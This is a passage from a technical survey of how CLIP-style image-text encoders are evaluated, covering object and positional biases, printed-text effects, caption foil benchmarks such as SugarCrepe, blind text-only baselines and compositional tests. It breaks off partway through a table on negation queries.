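Incomplete captions also affect which parts of a picture most influence its embedding. Schrodi and colleagues measured how much more similar the embeddings of two images are when the images show the same object than when they don't, and subtracted the same difference for shared attributes such as colour. They call a positive result object bias, and most of the 98 dual encoders they studied had it. The bias depends on how reliably captions mention something that is in the picture, rather than on how common the words are. Attribute words are more common than object words in the captions of LAION-2B, a large web collection. Schrodi and colleagues also trained five models on the digit images, each with a different property always mentioned in the captions, and each model became most sensitive to that property.

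"Red" may affect the score for "a red cube" less than "cube" does, because people who write captions often leave out the colour. But a model with less bias toward objects doesn't necessarily recognise attributes better. Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation between object bias and attribute recognition across the models.

An object's position in the frame may also affect the score. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) approximates an image's embedding by a weighted sum of the embeddings of concept words, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. "Dog" gets a high weight when the dog is in the centre of the picture, but not when it is at the edge. The paper concludes that CLIP's embeddings emphasise large, central objects, though this part of its evidence consists of individual examples. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) reports a different pattern for one version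 of CLIP, in which accuracy is higher when the relevant part is at the beginning or end of the image than when it is in the middle. Either effect could make one photograph of a dog score higher than another with the same caption.

For text, both *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* and *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) find an advantage for early words. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* took the first two sentences of long captions, about 47 word fragments on average, and put up to five copies of "This is a photo." in front of them. The added sentences carry no information and the text still fitted within the models' limits, but retrieval became worse in CLIP, SigLIP and SigLIP 2. Padding at the front both lengthens a caption and moves its content back, so separating the two effects would require a test with the same padding at the end. In an ordinary collection, word position is also hard to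 separate from object size, because people tend to mention the main object first. A high score for the first noun may reflect its place in the sentence, the size of the object or both.

Words printed in a picture can affect a model's label more than the object shown. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, show a photograph of a cat that CLIP labels a goose once the word "Goose" is written across it. They found the parts of the image network that respond to lettering and reduced their effect. Across five versions of CLIP and four sets of such images, this raised accuracy by up to 46.9%, and it lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by at most 1%. Those images had misleading words added on purpose. In an unedited collection, shop signs, packaging and captions inside the picture usually name what is there, so printed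 text will more often raise the score of a correct caption. A tester with only the scores would then conclude that the model had recognised a bakery when it had only matched the caption to the words on the sign.

### Relating word features to scores

In *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023) used existing labels to search systematically for such influences. Their data came from SVO-Probes, a collection of over 48,000 image-sentence pairs covering 421 verbs. Each sentence comes with a photograph that matches it and one that differs in the subject, verb or object. For example, a sentence about a girl sitting on grass might come with a second photograph of dogs sitting on grass. The researchers computed CLIP's score for each sentence with the matching photograph (P), its score with the mismatched one (N) and the difference D = P − N.

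They then labelled the words with features from dictionaries and other sources, including verb classes, frequency, number of meanings, concreteness (how far a word refers to something people can perceive) and broad categories such as food. They compared the mean scores of words with and without each yes-or-no feature, and calculated the correlation between each numerical feature and the score. They kept the features that passed a 5% significance test.

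| Feature of the sentence | Relation to CLIP's scores |
|---|---|
| Food word that fits both photographs | P higher by 0.042, N by 0.050 |
| Word related to money that fits both photographs | P higher by 0.036, N by 0.032 |
| More concrete words | P and N both higher, N by more |
| More frequent words | Scores higher, D almost unchanged |
| Words with more meanings | P almost unchanged, N lower |
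| More words in the sentence | D larger |

The food result shows why P alone is a poor measure. Both photographs show food, so both should score well, but they score higher than photographs whose shared words belong to other topics and fit just as well. Because N rises more than P, the gap between the right and wrong photographs is 0.008 smaller for sentences about food. Sentence length had a similar effect on raw scores. Six-word sentences with the wrong photograph often scored as high as three-word sentences with the right one. The same problem occurs in tests where the correct and altered captions differ in length.

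CLIP gave the right photograph the higher score in 88.78% of cases when the object differed, 86.87% when the subject did, and 81.45% when the verb did. This is good evidence of content matching. Castro and colleagues also conclude that CLIP behaves like a bag of words, partly because the distributions of P and N overlap so much. That doesn't follow from this design, because the wrong photograph lacks something the sentence names, so even a model that ignored word order could reject it.

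A correlation also doesn't establish the cause. D was 0.032 lower for sentences containing "sofa" when both photographs showed one. The cause might be the word itself or the kind of photograph in which sofas appear, where people look small in a cluttered room. Testing many features also risks false positives. If a researcher tested 1,000 features and none had any effect, about 50 would still pass at the 5% level. Castro and colleagues warn that "person", "man" and "woman" are far more common than other words in SVO-Probes, and that some dictionary categories ignore the different meanings of a word. Their method is best used to find features to test in controlled experiments.

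### Comparing neighbours among images and captions

Another possible pattern is that photographs with similar embeddings from an image encoder also have captions with similar embeddings from a text encoder. Testing for it requires comparing images only with images and captions only with captions, so it needs no image-text scores, and the two encoders can come from different models and have embeddings of different lengths.

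A common measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each item in a collection, the tester lists the k items with the closest images and the k items with the closest captions, then calculates the share of items that the two lists have in common. The overlap is the average of these shares over all items. Here is an invented collection of five items with k = 2.

| Item | Closest images | Closest captions | Shared |
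|---|---|---|---|
| A: bird on a branch | B, E | B, E | 2 |
| B: bird in flight | A, E | A, D | 1 |
| C: red bus | D, A | D, B | 1 |
| D: fire engine | C, B | C, B | 2 |
| E: sunset over the sea | B, A | A, C | 1 |

The lists share 7 of 10 entries, so the overlap is 0.7. In a collection of n items, random lists of k entries would share k/(n − 1) of their entries on average. This is 0.5 for five items with k = 2 and 0.01 for 1,000 items with k = 10, so interpreting an overlap requires knowing the size of the collection.

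Minyoung Huh and colleagues used this measure in 2024 for *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which proposes that sufficiently well-trained models converge on equivalent representations, whatever kind of data they learn from. Two follow-up studies, summarised in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues, 2026), limit this claim. Koepke and colleagues found that the agreement between images and captions weakens in larger collections and mostly reflects broad similarity of subject. Gröger and colleagues corrected for effects of model size and found that close neighbours still agreed, but found little evidence that the spaces as a whole converge. The agreement probably weakens because any two bird photographs are close neighbours in a small collection, while in a large one the closest neighbours share a pose or a background that captions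 rarely mention.

Even image and text encoders trained together may order a class's more distant neighbours differently. Schrodi and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each object class, then compared the ranking of each class's neighbours in the image embeddings with the ranking in the text embeddings. Identical rankings would give a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.5 and reversed ones 1. For CLIP on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the distance was 0.34. In the other nine combinations of model and dataset, it was between 0.49 and 0.51. The measure weights all neighbours equally, so whether a trout is closer to a lorry or to a clock counts as much as the order of its nearest neighbours. It can therefore hide agreement among the closest few.

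Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, argue that images and captions disagree because they contain different information. They compared the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two COCO photographs with that between the embeddings of their captions. A photograph of red buses in a city street and one of an old building with a spire had a similarity of 0.96, but their captions had a similarity of 0.44. Two photographs of small birds on branches had a similarity of −0.06, but their captions were nearly identical (0.97). The image and caption similarities differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs.

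The measure of disagreement between two encoders is the root-mean-square difference between their cosine similarities. It was 0.05 for two related text encoders, and the other results are reported as multiples of that value.

| Encoders compared | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Two related text encoders | 1.0 |
| Two related image encoders | 1.3 |
| Image encoder and text encoder | 3.3 |
| CLIP's image encoder and CLIP's text encoder | 2.9 |
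| Image encoder and CLIP's image encoder | 10.9 |
| Text encoder and CLIP's text encoder | 11.2 |

Gideoni and colleagues emphasise that the mismatch between images and text is about three times the mismatch within one kind of data, and that CLIP's joint training hardly reduces it. But the baselines within one kind of data compare larger and smaller models from the same family. The last two rows compare encoders from different families on the same kind of input, and their mismatch is over three times as large as the one between images and text. The narrow regions that CLIP's embeddings occupy may account for much of this. If one encoder's cosines average 0.5 and another's average 0, the mismatch is at least 0.5, or ten on this scale, even if both encoders rank all pairs in the same order. The factor of three is therefore weak evidence about vision and language in general, and the individual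 examples are more convincing.

### Why agreement does not tie a word to an image

Gjølbye and colleagues found that DINOv3, an image model trained without captions, can organise words by meaning, although some of its training pictures contain writing. They printed 1,481 words and names on photographs and compared the resulting embeddings. In the two largest DINOv3 models, a country's capital was among its ten nearest neighbours 60% of the time, compared with 55% for CLIP's image encoder and 2% for an untrained network. The rates for synonyms were lower, at 6% and 10% for the two DINOv3 models and 20% for CLIP. Shared spelling is unlikely to explain the results for capitals, since related words had about as many letters in common as random pairs.

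Orderly relations among words don't require training on captions, so finding them in a model is not evidence that it learned what the words refer to by matching pictures with texts. The result also suggests that printed text may affect the scores of more captions than the goose example implies. If a printed "Berlin" moves an image's embedding close to that of a printed "Germany", a sign in an image might affect the scores of captions that share no words with the sign.

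Gjølbye and colleagues also report that in the large DINOv3 models, the embedding of a printed word such as "tiger" points in a similar direction to the average embedding of tiger photographs, even without a fitted map between them. This connects a word to a kind of object, but within a single image encoder that receives the word as a picture, so it cannot show whether a separate text encoder makes the same connection.

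Agreement between neighbourhoods is weaker evidence of grounding. The tester must already know which caption belongs to which image to calculate the overlap, so the measure assumes the link that a grounding test should establish. The overlap can also be perfect when the link is wrong. Suppose images of cats and dogs lie close together and equally far from images of buses, and the words "cat", "dog" and "bus" are arranged the same way. If "cat" and "dog" swap places, every neighbourhood still agrees, but both words now go with the wrong animal.

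Real collections are less symmetrical, so their structure might reveal the right pairing. Gideoni and colleagues tested whether training makes use of it. They joined a trained image network to a trained language network. Both already recognised certain concepts, and the joint training excluded every image-text pair with those concepts. The combined model then chose among 1,000 texts, one for each ImageNet class. It picked the right text for 3.8% of images of the excluded concepts, compared with 81.0% for a model trained on all the pairs. In a larger model that writes descriptions, the figures were 21.5% and 87.3%. Guessing among 1,000 texts would give 0.1%, so some knowledge carried over, but the networks mostly needed examples of a word together with its object. A different way of joining them might do better. For a dual encoder, the evidence that a word goes with an image still has to come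 from the image-text scores.

### Separating the match from everything else

Some of these influences can be removed by arithmetic. Write each image embedding as the average image embedding plus a remainder, v = μ<sub>I</sub> + v′, and each text embedding as t = μ<sub>T</sub> + t′. The score is then

$$v\cdot t=\mu_I\cdot\mu_T+v'\cdot\mu_T+\mu_I\cdot t'+v'\cdot t'$$

The first term is the same for every pair, the second depends only on the image, the third depends only on the caption, and the last depends on the particular pairing of image and caption. Subtracting the averages from the embeddings (centring) leaves only this last term. A tester with access to the scores can also calculate it by subtracting from each score the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the mean of the whole table.

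These invented scores show the effect:

| | "a dog" | "a bird" | "a red bus on a busy street" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog photograph | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Bird photograph | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Bus photograph | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Mean | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The long caption has the highest score with all three photographs. After centring, the dog photograph scores 0.23 − 0.22 − 0.17 + 0.20 = 0.04 with "a dog" and 0.25 − 0.22 − 0.25 + 0.20 = −0.02 with the bus caption. Every correct pair now scores 0.04 and every other pair −0.02.

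The means depend on the collection. If half the photographs showed buses, the bus caption would have a high mean partly because it was often correct, and centring would remove some of the match along with the offset. Taking the means from a separate, varied set of photographs is safer. Centring also can't create a match where none exists. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) notes that embeddings can have a gap of zero and still not be aligned, as would happen if someone shuffled the captions.

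Closing the modality gap does not reliably improve a model. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites experiments in which narrowing it after training lowered performance, and *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that the gap has "no single task-independent consequence or remedy". A search product ranks by its raw scores, so a tester needs those to know how the product behaves. To learn whether the match between image and caption affects the scores, the tester also needs the centred scores.

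Paired differences remove more specific influences. For each printed word, Gjølbye and colleagues embedded a photograph with the word on it and the same photograph with a scrambled patch of the same colour in the same place, then subtracted one embedding from the other. They averaged the differences over 96 backgrounds, so the result depended on the lettering and very little on the scene. The closest equivalent in an unedited collection is Castro and colleagues' D, which compares two photographs for one sentence. It cancels effects of the sentence alone, such as its length, but not an offset between the photographs, which has to be handled separately in paired tests.

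With photographs, the tester can instead match the size of the objects, since COCO's annotations include a box around each one. For example, a photograph in which a dog fills a fifth of the frame can be compared with one in which a cat does. The tester can also match captions for length and for where they mention the object, and use a text detector to exclude pictures with writing in them. Chowers and colleagues report that changing only the template around a class name, from "a photo of a" to a similar phrase, can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%, so it is safer to average over several phrasings.

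Matching works only for features that sometimes appear separately. If almost every photograph of a surfboard also shows the sea, there are too few photographs of surfboards without the sea to make a comparison, and a high score for "surfboard" may depend on the water.

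## Choosing between a correct and an altered caption

A tester can keep one photograph and alter its caption instead of searching for photographs that differ in only one respect. The tester changes a word or two to make the true caption false, and researchers call the result a foil. The model passes if the true caption scores higher with the photograph than the foil does. With one foil per photograph, a model that guesses would pass half the time.

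Keeping the image fixed removes some of the offsets that complicate unedited collections. Split the image embedding into the average and a remainder again, v = μ<sub>I</sub> + v′. If t is the embedding of the true caption and f that of the foil, the difference between their scores is

$$v\cdot t-v\cdot f=\mu_I\cdot(t-f)+v'\cdot(t-f)$$

The terms that depend only on the image have cancelled. The term μ<sub>I</sub>·(t − f) is the same for every image and measures how much higher the correct caption scores than the altered one on average. Only v′·(t − f) depends on this image. The model passes whenever the sum of the two terms is positive, so we can't tell from a pass which term was responsible.

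### From replaced words to SugarCrepe

*FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption* (2017) used foils before CLIP existed. Each foil replaces one word, such as "bicycle", in a COCO caption. The replaced word had to appear in more than one person's caption for the photograph, and the researchers kept the candidate foil that was hardest for an image-captioning model. The systems they tested had to judge whether a caption was correct, find the wrong word and supply the right one.

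VALSE, a benchmark from 2022, extended foils to counting, plurals, actions, spatial relations and the existence of objects. ARO, which Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues published in 2023, focuses on attributes, relations and word order. One of its rules turns "the crouched cat and the open door" into "the open cat and the crouched door".

Rules for altering captions often produce absurd sentences. In *SUGARCREPE*, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) list "The grass is eating the horse" among the altered captions in the ARO benchmark. They tested two programs that never receive the image, one that rates a sentence's plausibility and one that checks its grammar. These programs outperformed the best of 17 CLIP models on nine of ten existing benchmark tasks.

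Hsieh and colleagues' replacement, SugarCrepe, has 7,512 examples. ChatGPT wrote the altered captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible, and people removed any that were true of the picture. Hsieh and colleagues then used one program to score each caption's plausibility and another to score its grammar. They discarded examples until, on each score, the true caption beat the altered one by any given amount about as often as it lost by that amount, so picking the caption with the higher score would do no better than chance.

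SugarCrepe uses three kinds of edit.

- *Replace* puts a new object, attribute or relation in place of the right one, for example "standing in front of a laptop" for "sitting in front of a laptop". A model can reject the foil by recognising that something it names is missing.
- *Swap* exchanges two things already in the caption. "Man swinging tennis racket while group of people watches" becomes "Group of people swinging tennis racket while man watches". Every word still fits the picture, so rejecting the foil by its content requires binding.
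- *Add* inserts a false detail and leaves the rest true, as when "a red fire hydrant on a city sidewalk" gains a trash can.

Hsieh and colleagues left out shuffled captions, which are rarely fluent, and negated ones, because a "no" or "not" would give the foil away.

### Scoring captions without the picture

Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, examined 17 benchmarks, including SugarCrepe, VALSE and ARO. The benchmarks range in size from 300 to 243,099 examples. Ten test only the choice of caption, two test only the choice of image, and five test both. In many of them, people wrote the true captions while templates or language models produced the altered ones, so a model can use signs of how a caption was produced to identify the true one.

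To measure this, Udandarao and colleagues built blind baselines, methods that receive both captions but no picture. One uses LLaMA2-13B, a language model that gives each word fragment a probability based on the fragments before it. The baseline adds up the logarithms of these probabilities for each caption and chooses the caption with the higher total. A variant first divides each total by the number of fragments in the caption.

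Dividing the total by the number of fragments can change which caption is chosen. As an invented example, suppose the hydrant caption has 8 fragments and a total of −24, or −3 per fragment. Adding "and a trash can" brings in 4 fragments that lower the total by 8, so the foil has a total of −32, or about −2.67 per fragment. The foil therefore has a higher average than the true caption despite its lower total. Because every extra fragment lowers the total, choosing by total nearly always means choosing the shorter caption.

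The other baselines are captioning models trained on 1.28 billion samples from a web collection, either with the images or on the text alone. Some versions were then trained further on COCO. At test time, they also score only the text, averaging the score over its fragments. These are the accuracies on SugarCrepe, in percent.

| Edit | CLIP | LLaMA, total | LLaMA, average | Best blind captioner |
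|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace object | 90.9 | 46.3 | 43.2 | 71.6 |
| Replace attribute | 80.0 | 59.0 | 55.3 | 74.0 |
| Replace relation | 69.2 | 67.4 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Swap objects | 61.4 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 74.4 |
| Swap attributes | 64.0 | 69.5 | 71.5 | 78.4 |
| Add object | 77.2 | 92.0 | 16.3 | 97.8 |
| Add attribute | 68.2 | 93.6 | 51.6 | 99.3 |
| Average | 72.9 | 70.9 | 52.5 | 82.4 |

The last column shows the model with the highest average, a captioner trained with images and then on COCO. It beats CLIP by 9.5 points without seeing any of the test pictures. The 16.3% for added objects is also a sign of bias, because a method that always chose the caption with the *lower* average would be right 83.7% of the time.

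Training on COCO raised this captioner's average from 79.0% to 82.4%. SugarCrepe's true captions also come from COCO, so learning the style of COCO captions probably helps the model identify the true ones.

Blind methods also scored higher than CLIP on VALSE (65.4% against 64.0%) and on VL-Checklist, another test with replaced words (79.2% against 71.6%). The VALSE results vary widely by type of foil. LLaMA reaches 88.6% and CLIP 68.6% on foils that exchange who does what to whom, presumably because one version is usually an odd thing to write. No blind method gets above 51.0% when the foil changes a small number, while CLIP reaches 62.5%. These counting foils are better evidence about vision, even though CLIP's accuracy on them is lower.

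SugarCrepe's balancing step left differences between true and altered captions that some text programs can still detect. The grammar program that Hsieh and colleagues used for balancing picks the true caption 52.7% of the time, close to chance, as intended. But two related programs score 67.8% and 68.5%, and a general language model scores 79.5%. Udandarao and colleagues recommend drawing true and altered captions from the same source, using several of each per image, and asking models to match several images and captions at once.

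### Whether CLIP uses the same shortcut

A dual encoder whose image network output the same vector for every picture would still rank captions, because the text embeddings differ. If its ranking matched the best blind captioner's, it would score 82.4% on SugarCrepe without using vision. CLIP's score of 72.9% is therefore not enough to show that CLIP used the pictures.

The captioner's success also does not show that CLIP ignored the images. The table suggests that the two reach similar averages in different ways. CLIP does best on replaced objects, where LLaMA is below chance and the captioner has its lowest accuracy. On added attributes, where the captioner is almost perfect, CLIP gets only 68.2%. A model that relied on the captioner's shortcut should do best where the shortcut works best. Across the seven kinds of edit, however, the correlation between CLIP's accuracy and the captioner's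 is about −0.2, though seven values are too few to establish much.

CLIP's training also does little to encourage the shortcut. Every caption in a training batch is real, and each is the right answer for one image and a wrong answer for the rest, so scoring natural sentences above unnatural ones would not help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

Scores from models trained further on foils are more suspect. Yuksekgonul and colleagues made NegCLIP by continuing CLIP's training with a shuffled version of every caption added to the batch. A shuffled caption is never the right answer, so the model can lower its loss by giving scrambled text a low score with every image, without comparing the text to the image. Hsieh and colleagues found that earlier benchmarks had greatly overestimated the gains from this kind of training, which were much smaller on SugarCrepe.

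A tester with access to the scores can check for the shortcut by scoring both captions against many unrelated pictures. Suppose the true caption scores 0.27 with its own photograph and the foil scores 0.25. If they average 0.19 and 0.17 over 1,000 other photographs, the average gap is also 0.02, so passing the item is no evidence that the model used the image. If both average 0.18, the whole gap comes from the match with this photograph. This control estimates the term μ<sub>I</sub>·(t − f) for the model under test, whereas LLaMA's accuracy measures only how easy the benchmark is for a different model.

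### Adding one false detail

People who search for photographs often start with a short phrase and then add to it. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026) tested what happens when the addition is wrong. They append one plausible but false detail to a short correct phrase, the anchor, to make a "half-truth". The model passes if it scores the anchor as more similar to the image than the half-truth.

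A language model split real captions into phrases for things ("brown horse") and phrases for relations ("person riding horse"), and generated a minimally changed version of each that was meant to be false. Two other models screened the altered phrases against the pictures. The researchers checked the rest by hand and discarded any that were true or ambiguous, which left 1,437 comparisons, of which 757 add a thing and 680 add a relation.

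On the main set of 509 comparisons from COCO, CLIP scored the anchor higher than the foil in only 34.0% of cases. The figure was 40.2% when the addition was a thing and 27.8% when it was a relation. It was 28.6% with foils from a different language model and 36.1% on photographs from another collection, so the result does not depend on a single set of foils.

The way the texts are built helps explain the low figure for relations. The half-truth is the anchor, the word "and", and a false relation involving the anchor. For the anchor "elephants" and a picture of elephants near a log, it would read "elephants and elephants away from the log". In the hand-checked relation foils, either the relation word is wrong or the two participants are swapped, so both things named are normally in the picture. A model that responds only to the nouns would tend to score the longer text higher, since "log"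 is correct. The 27.8% is therefore evidence of a failure with relations and roles, not evidence that naming absent objects raises the score.

Kargi and colleagues also trained CLIP further on COCO with a loss that compares each phrase of a caption with its false version. The resulting model, CS-CLIP, passed 76.4% of the main comparisons, against 53.8% for NegCLIP. The same training without the false versions reached only 47.7%, so they account for most of the improvement.

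Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the foils' style, since the same language model wrote the foils for CS-CLIP's training and for the main comparisons. CS-CLIP's accuracy fell to 67.2% on foils from the other language model, still far above CLIP's. The further training also lowered average accuracy at classifying images under written labels from 63.6% to 59.9%.

### Do longer captions simply score higher?

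The half-truth is always longer than the anchor, so a program that always chose the shorter text would pass every comparison, and one that always chose the longer text would fail them all. CLIP's 34.0% could therefore come from a general tendency to score longer text higher, and CS-CLIP's 76.4% from a tendency to score shorter text higher.

The added length may itself raise the score, since Castro and colleagues found that longer sentences tended to score higher. SugarCrepe also contains false additions, but CLIP chose the true caption 77.2% of the time for added objects and 68.2% for added attributes. The most obvious difference is that SugarCrepe adds to a whole caption, while the half-truth test adds to a bare noun phrase. Perhaps lengthening a very short text raises its score whatever the new words are, and the effect fades once the text is as long as a normal caption.

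Kargi and colleagues' control uses a correct addition, A⁺, alongside the anchor A and the half-truth A⁻. The model passes only if the correct addition raises the score and the false one lowers it:

$$s(I,A^+)>s(I,A)>s(I,A^-)$$

A program that ranked the texts by length alone would always fail, because both additions are longer than the anchor. One that ranked the three texts at random would pass 16.7% of the time. CLIP passed 18.9% of the time, NegCLIP 32.2% and CS-CLIP 58.2%.

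Correct additions to a caption raised CS-CLIP's similarity score in at least 58.2% of cases, while false additions raised it in only 23.6%, so caption length cannot fully explain the changes in score.

Kargi and colleagues report that CLIP scores all three texts in the right order in 18.9% of cases, but not how often a correct addition raises the score by itself. That rate is at least 18.9%, and it could be as high as 84.9%, because a correct addition may also have raised the score in some or all of the 66.0% of cases where the half-truth beat the anchor. A rate near 84.9% would mean that CLIP's score responds to whether a detail is true, though not strongly enough. A rate near 66.0% would mean that true and false details raise the score equally often, which fits the data well. If each kind of addition raised the score 66% of the time, independently of the other, the right order would appear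 in 0.66 × 0.34, or about 22%, of cases, slightly more than CLIP's 18.9%.

The half-truth test is therefore reliable evidence that adding a false detail often raises CLIP's score, which matters to anyone who uses CLIP for search. The test doesn't show whether CLIP fails to detect the falsehood or detects it but gives more weight to the extra words.

### Rewording without changing the meaning

A model could also pass a foil test because any change to the original caption lowers its score. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* by adding a reworded caption with the same meaning. The scores for one picture, which shows brown grass, were as follows.

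| Caption | CLIP | CLIP trained further on foils | CLIP trained further on foils and rewordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| "brown grass" (true) | 0.236 | 0.152 | 0.240 |
| "blue grass" (false) | 0.240 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| "chestnut grass" (true) | 0.249 | 0.134 | 0.241 |

After training on foils, the model ranked the "brown" caption above the "blue" one, as intended, but it also ranked the "chestnut" caption below the "blue" one. The model would have passed a test that used only the "brown" and "blue" captions.

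The full set has 56,191 rewordings. For about half, Kamath and colleagues wrote by hand a fixed substitute for each of the most common attributes and relations in an existing benchmark, such as "near" for "next to". For the rest, they reversed the order of ARO's phrases but kept each adjective with its noun, so "the crouched cat and the open door" became "the open door and the crouched cat". The model passes if the original and the rewording both score higher than the foil. People passed 99% of the time.

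CLIP's performance fell by 12.9% compared with the ordinary test according to the paper's abstract, or 14.9% according to its introduction. However, the new criterion is harder to meet by chance. A program ranking the three captions at random would go from 50% to 33%, a drop of almost 17 points. If the paper's figures are percentage points, CLIP's drop is no larger than the stricter criterion alone could produce. The worst of seven models further trained on foils fell by 38.7%, which chance can't explain. These models had learned that an edited caption is probably wrong.

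Training on rewordings as well as foils reduced the problem, but only for the kind of edit in the training data. Training on reordered phrases did not help with substituted words, or vice versa. The models seem to have learned which edits are harmless more than what the captions mean.

In *SUGARCREPE++ Dataset*, Dumpala, Jaiswal and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to 4,757 of SugarCrepe's replacements and swaps. A language model wrote a second true caption for each image, and two experts corrected its mistakes. For example, one image has the true captions "A tractor and two boats beside the water" and "Couple of boats and a tractor located next to the water", and both must score higher than the foil, "A tractor and two boats far from the water". The foil shares more words with the first caption than the second caption does, so counting shared words leads to the wrong answer.

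The second true caption in SugarCrepe++ also makes it less useful for a model to recognize machine-written text. In SugarCrepe, a person wrote the true caption and a machine wrote the foil, but in SugarCrepe++ the model must also score the foil below a true caption written by a machine. Swapped objects and attributes were the hardest, and on most kinds of edit the best models scored 10 to 50 points below people. Kargi and colleagues report 59.7% for CLIP on SugarCrepe++ and 76.8% on SugarCrepe. Part of that difference again comes from the stricter criterion, and SugarCrepe++ also leaves out foils made by adding details.

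Dumpala and colleagues also ran a version of the test without images, which requires access to the model's embeddings. A model passed if the two correct captions were more similar to each other than either was to the altered one. They conclude that the text encoders are the main obstacle to better results.

### Longer captions and their parts

Models make more errors on captions with more objects, attributes and relations, and many researchers blame the difficulty of combining the parts. Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Sources of Compositional Failure in Vision-Language Models*, tried to measure that difficulty separately. They wrote captions from annotated lists of what is in a photograph. One caption, "There is a dark brown sofa in the living room. There is a ceiling," has five elements: three objects, one attribute and one relation.

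In the combined version, the model has to score the whole caption above five foils, each with one element changed. In the split version, it has to score each of five short captions above a single foil with the corresponding change, such as "There is a sofa in the image" above "There is a chair in the image". It passes the split version only if it gets all five right. If it passes the split version more often than the combined one, the difference shows how much harder it is for the model to handle everything in one caption.

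OpenCLIP, an openly trained version of CLIP, lost little accuracy from combining the parts of captions about objects and their attributes. It passed 55.7% of combined and 55.3% of split captions with two elements, and 7.5% and 9.6% with twelve. The loss from combining averaged 2.4 points, while accuracy on both kinds of caption fell by more than 45 points between two and twelve elements. For captions with objects and relations, the loss from combining averaged 17.6 points. CE-CLIP, a model trained on foils, did better on combined than on split captions throughout. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that combining the parts explains only some of the decline.

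That conclusion is plausible, but much of the decline comes from the scoring, which requires OpenCLIP to get every short caption right. Adding more short captions lowers the pass rate even if each one is no harder. If OpenCLIP is equally likely to get each one right, independently of the others, a 55.3% pass rate with two elements implies 74% accuracy on each, and a 9.6% pass rate with twelve implies 82%.

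The combined version is also easier to pass by luck. With twelve elements, a random ranking passes it one time in 13, compared with one time in 4,096 for the split version. Most models still score higher on the split version, which is good evidence that combining hurts performance, but the different chance rates make the size of the gap hard to interpret.

OpenCLIP passed only 2.1% of twelve-element captions that combined objects, attributes and relations, well below the 7.7% expected from random ranking. Some foils may have been true, because a program replaced each element with something absent from the photograph's annotations, and annotations are never complete. Gandhi and colleagues considered human checking infeasible at this scale. When Kargi and colleagues used a model to audit 1,000 of their automatically generated training foils, it classified 24.6% as accidentally true. Its labels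 often differed from people's, so that rate is uncertain. If the same rate applied here, only about 3% of captions with twelve foils would have no true foils.

A second experiment held the number of foils at four and varied the number of only one kind of element at a time. Each additional attribute in a caption lowered accuracy on attribute foils by roughly 2 to 4 points in all seven models, while additional elements of other kinds mostly had little effect or helped. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that elements of the same kind compete for limited capacity. A simpler possibility is that the model has to recognise more attributes to reject all the foils. If a caption has one attribute, all four foils change it, so recognising that attribute is enough, but the foils for a caption with four attributes may each change a different one, and the model then has to recognise all four.

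To check whether the foils could be identified by their fluency, Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-2, an older language model, to measure each caption's perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text. In the second experiment, they compared each true caption with whichever of its four foils had the closest perplexity. On a scale where 0 means the two groups overlap completely, the differences were below 0.1 for objects and attributes, which they call negligible, and about 0.26 for relations, which they call small.

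Overlap between the perplexities of true captions and foils doesn't rule out a shortcut within each pair. Suppose 20 true captions have perplexities of 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 400, and each one's foil is one point higher. The difference between the groups is then only 0.05, but choosing the caption with the lower perplexity gives the right answer every time. Gandhi and colleagues did not run a blind baseline, which would have tested this directly. SugarCrepe's history also suggests trying more than one language model.

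### Which of the four claims a correct choice supports

Tests that replace part of a caption can provide evidence that a model matches content to images, if the tester also measures how the model scores both captions against unrelated pictures. The strongest evidence in SugarCrepe is CLIP's 90.9% on replaced objects, since even the captioner trained on COCO reaches only 71.6% on the same test.

Changing only the caption cannot show which part of the picture a model relies on. A photograph of a surfboard at sea could score higher with "surfboard" than with "skateboard" because of the sea rather than the board.

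When swapped captions are used to test whether a model matches each colour to the right shape, a failure is more informative than a pass. Suppose the true caption is "a red cube and a blue sphere". If "a blue cube and a red sphere" scores at least as high, the similarity score does not reflect the correct pairing of colours and shapes in that picture. If the true caption scores higher, the reason may only be its wording. To rule that out, the tester needs a second picture for which the swapped caption is true, so that a model can't pass both tests by scoring the same wording higher each time. Winoground and similar benchmarks supply this second picture.

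These tests rely on scores alone, so they cannot establish that a model internally uses the information that distinguishes the correct caption from the altered one. A failure also does not show whether the image embedding lacks that information.

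## Searching images with "no", "and" and "neither"

Foil tests change the caption for a fixed picture, but a tester can also compare different pictures with a fixed text. The tester takes photographs in which people have marked the objects, ranks the photographs by their similarity to a query such as "no dog", and checks whether those that satisfy the query come first. Logical words suit this test because the annotations determine which photographs satisfy the query.

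The search compares every photograph with the same text, so the query's wording alone can't make one photograph score higher than another. However, some photographs may score higher than others with almost any text.

### Two measures on four photographs

These invented scores show how testers measure the result.

| Photograph | "a dog" | "no dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Dog on a sofa | 0.24 | 0.25 |
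| Cat | 0.25 | 0.24 |
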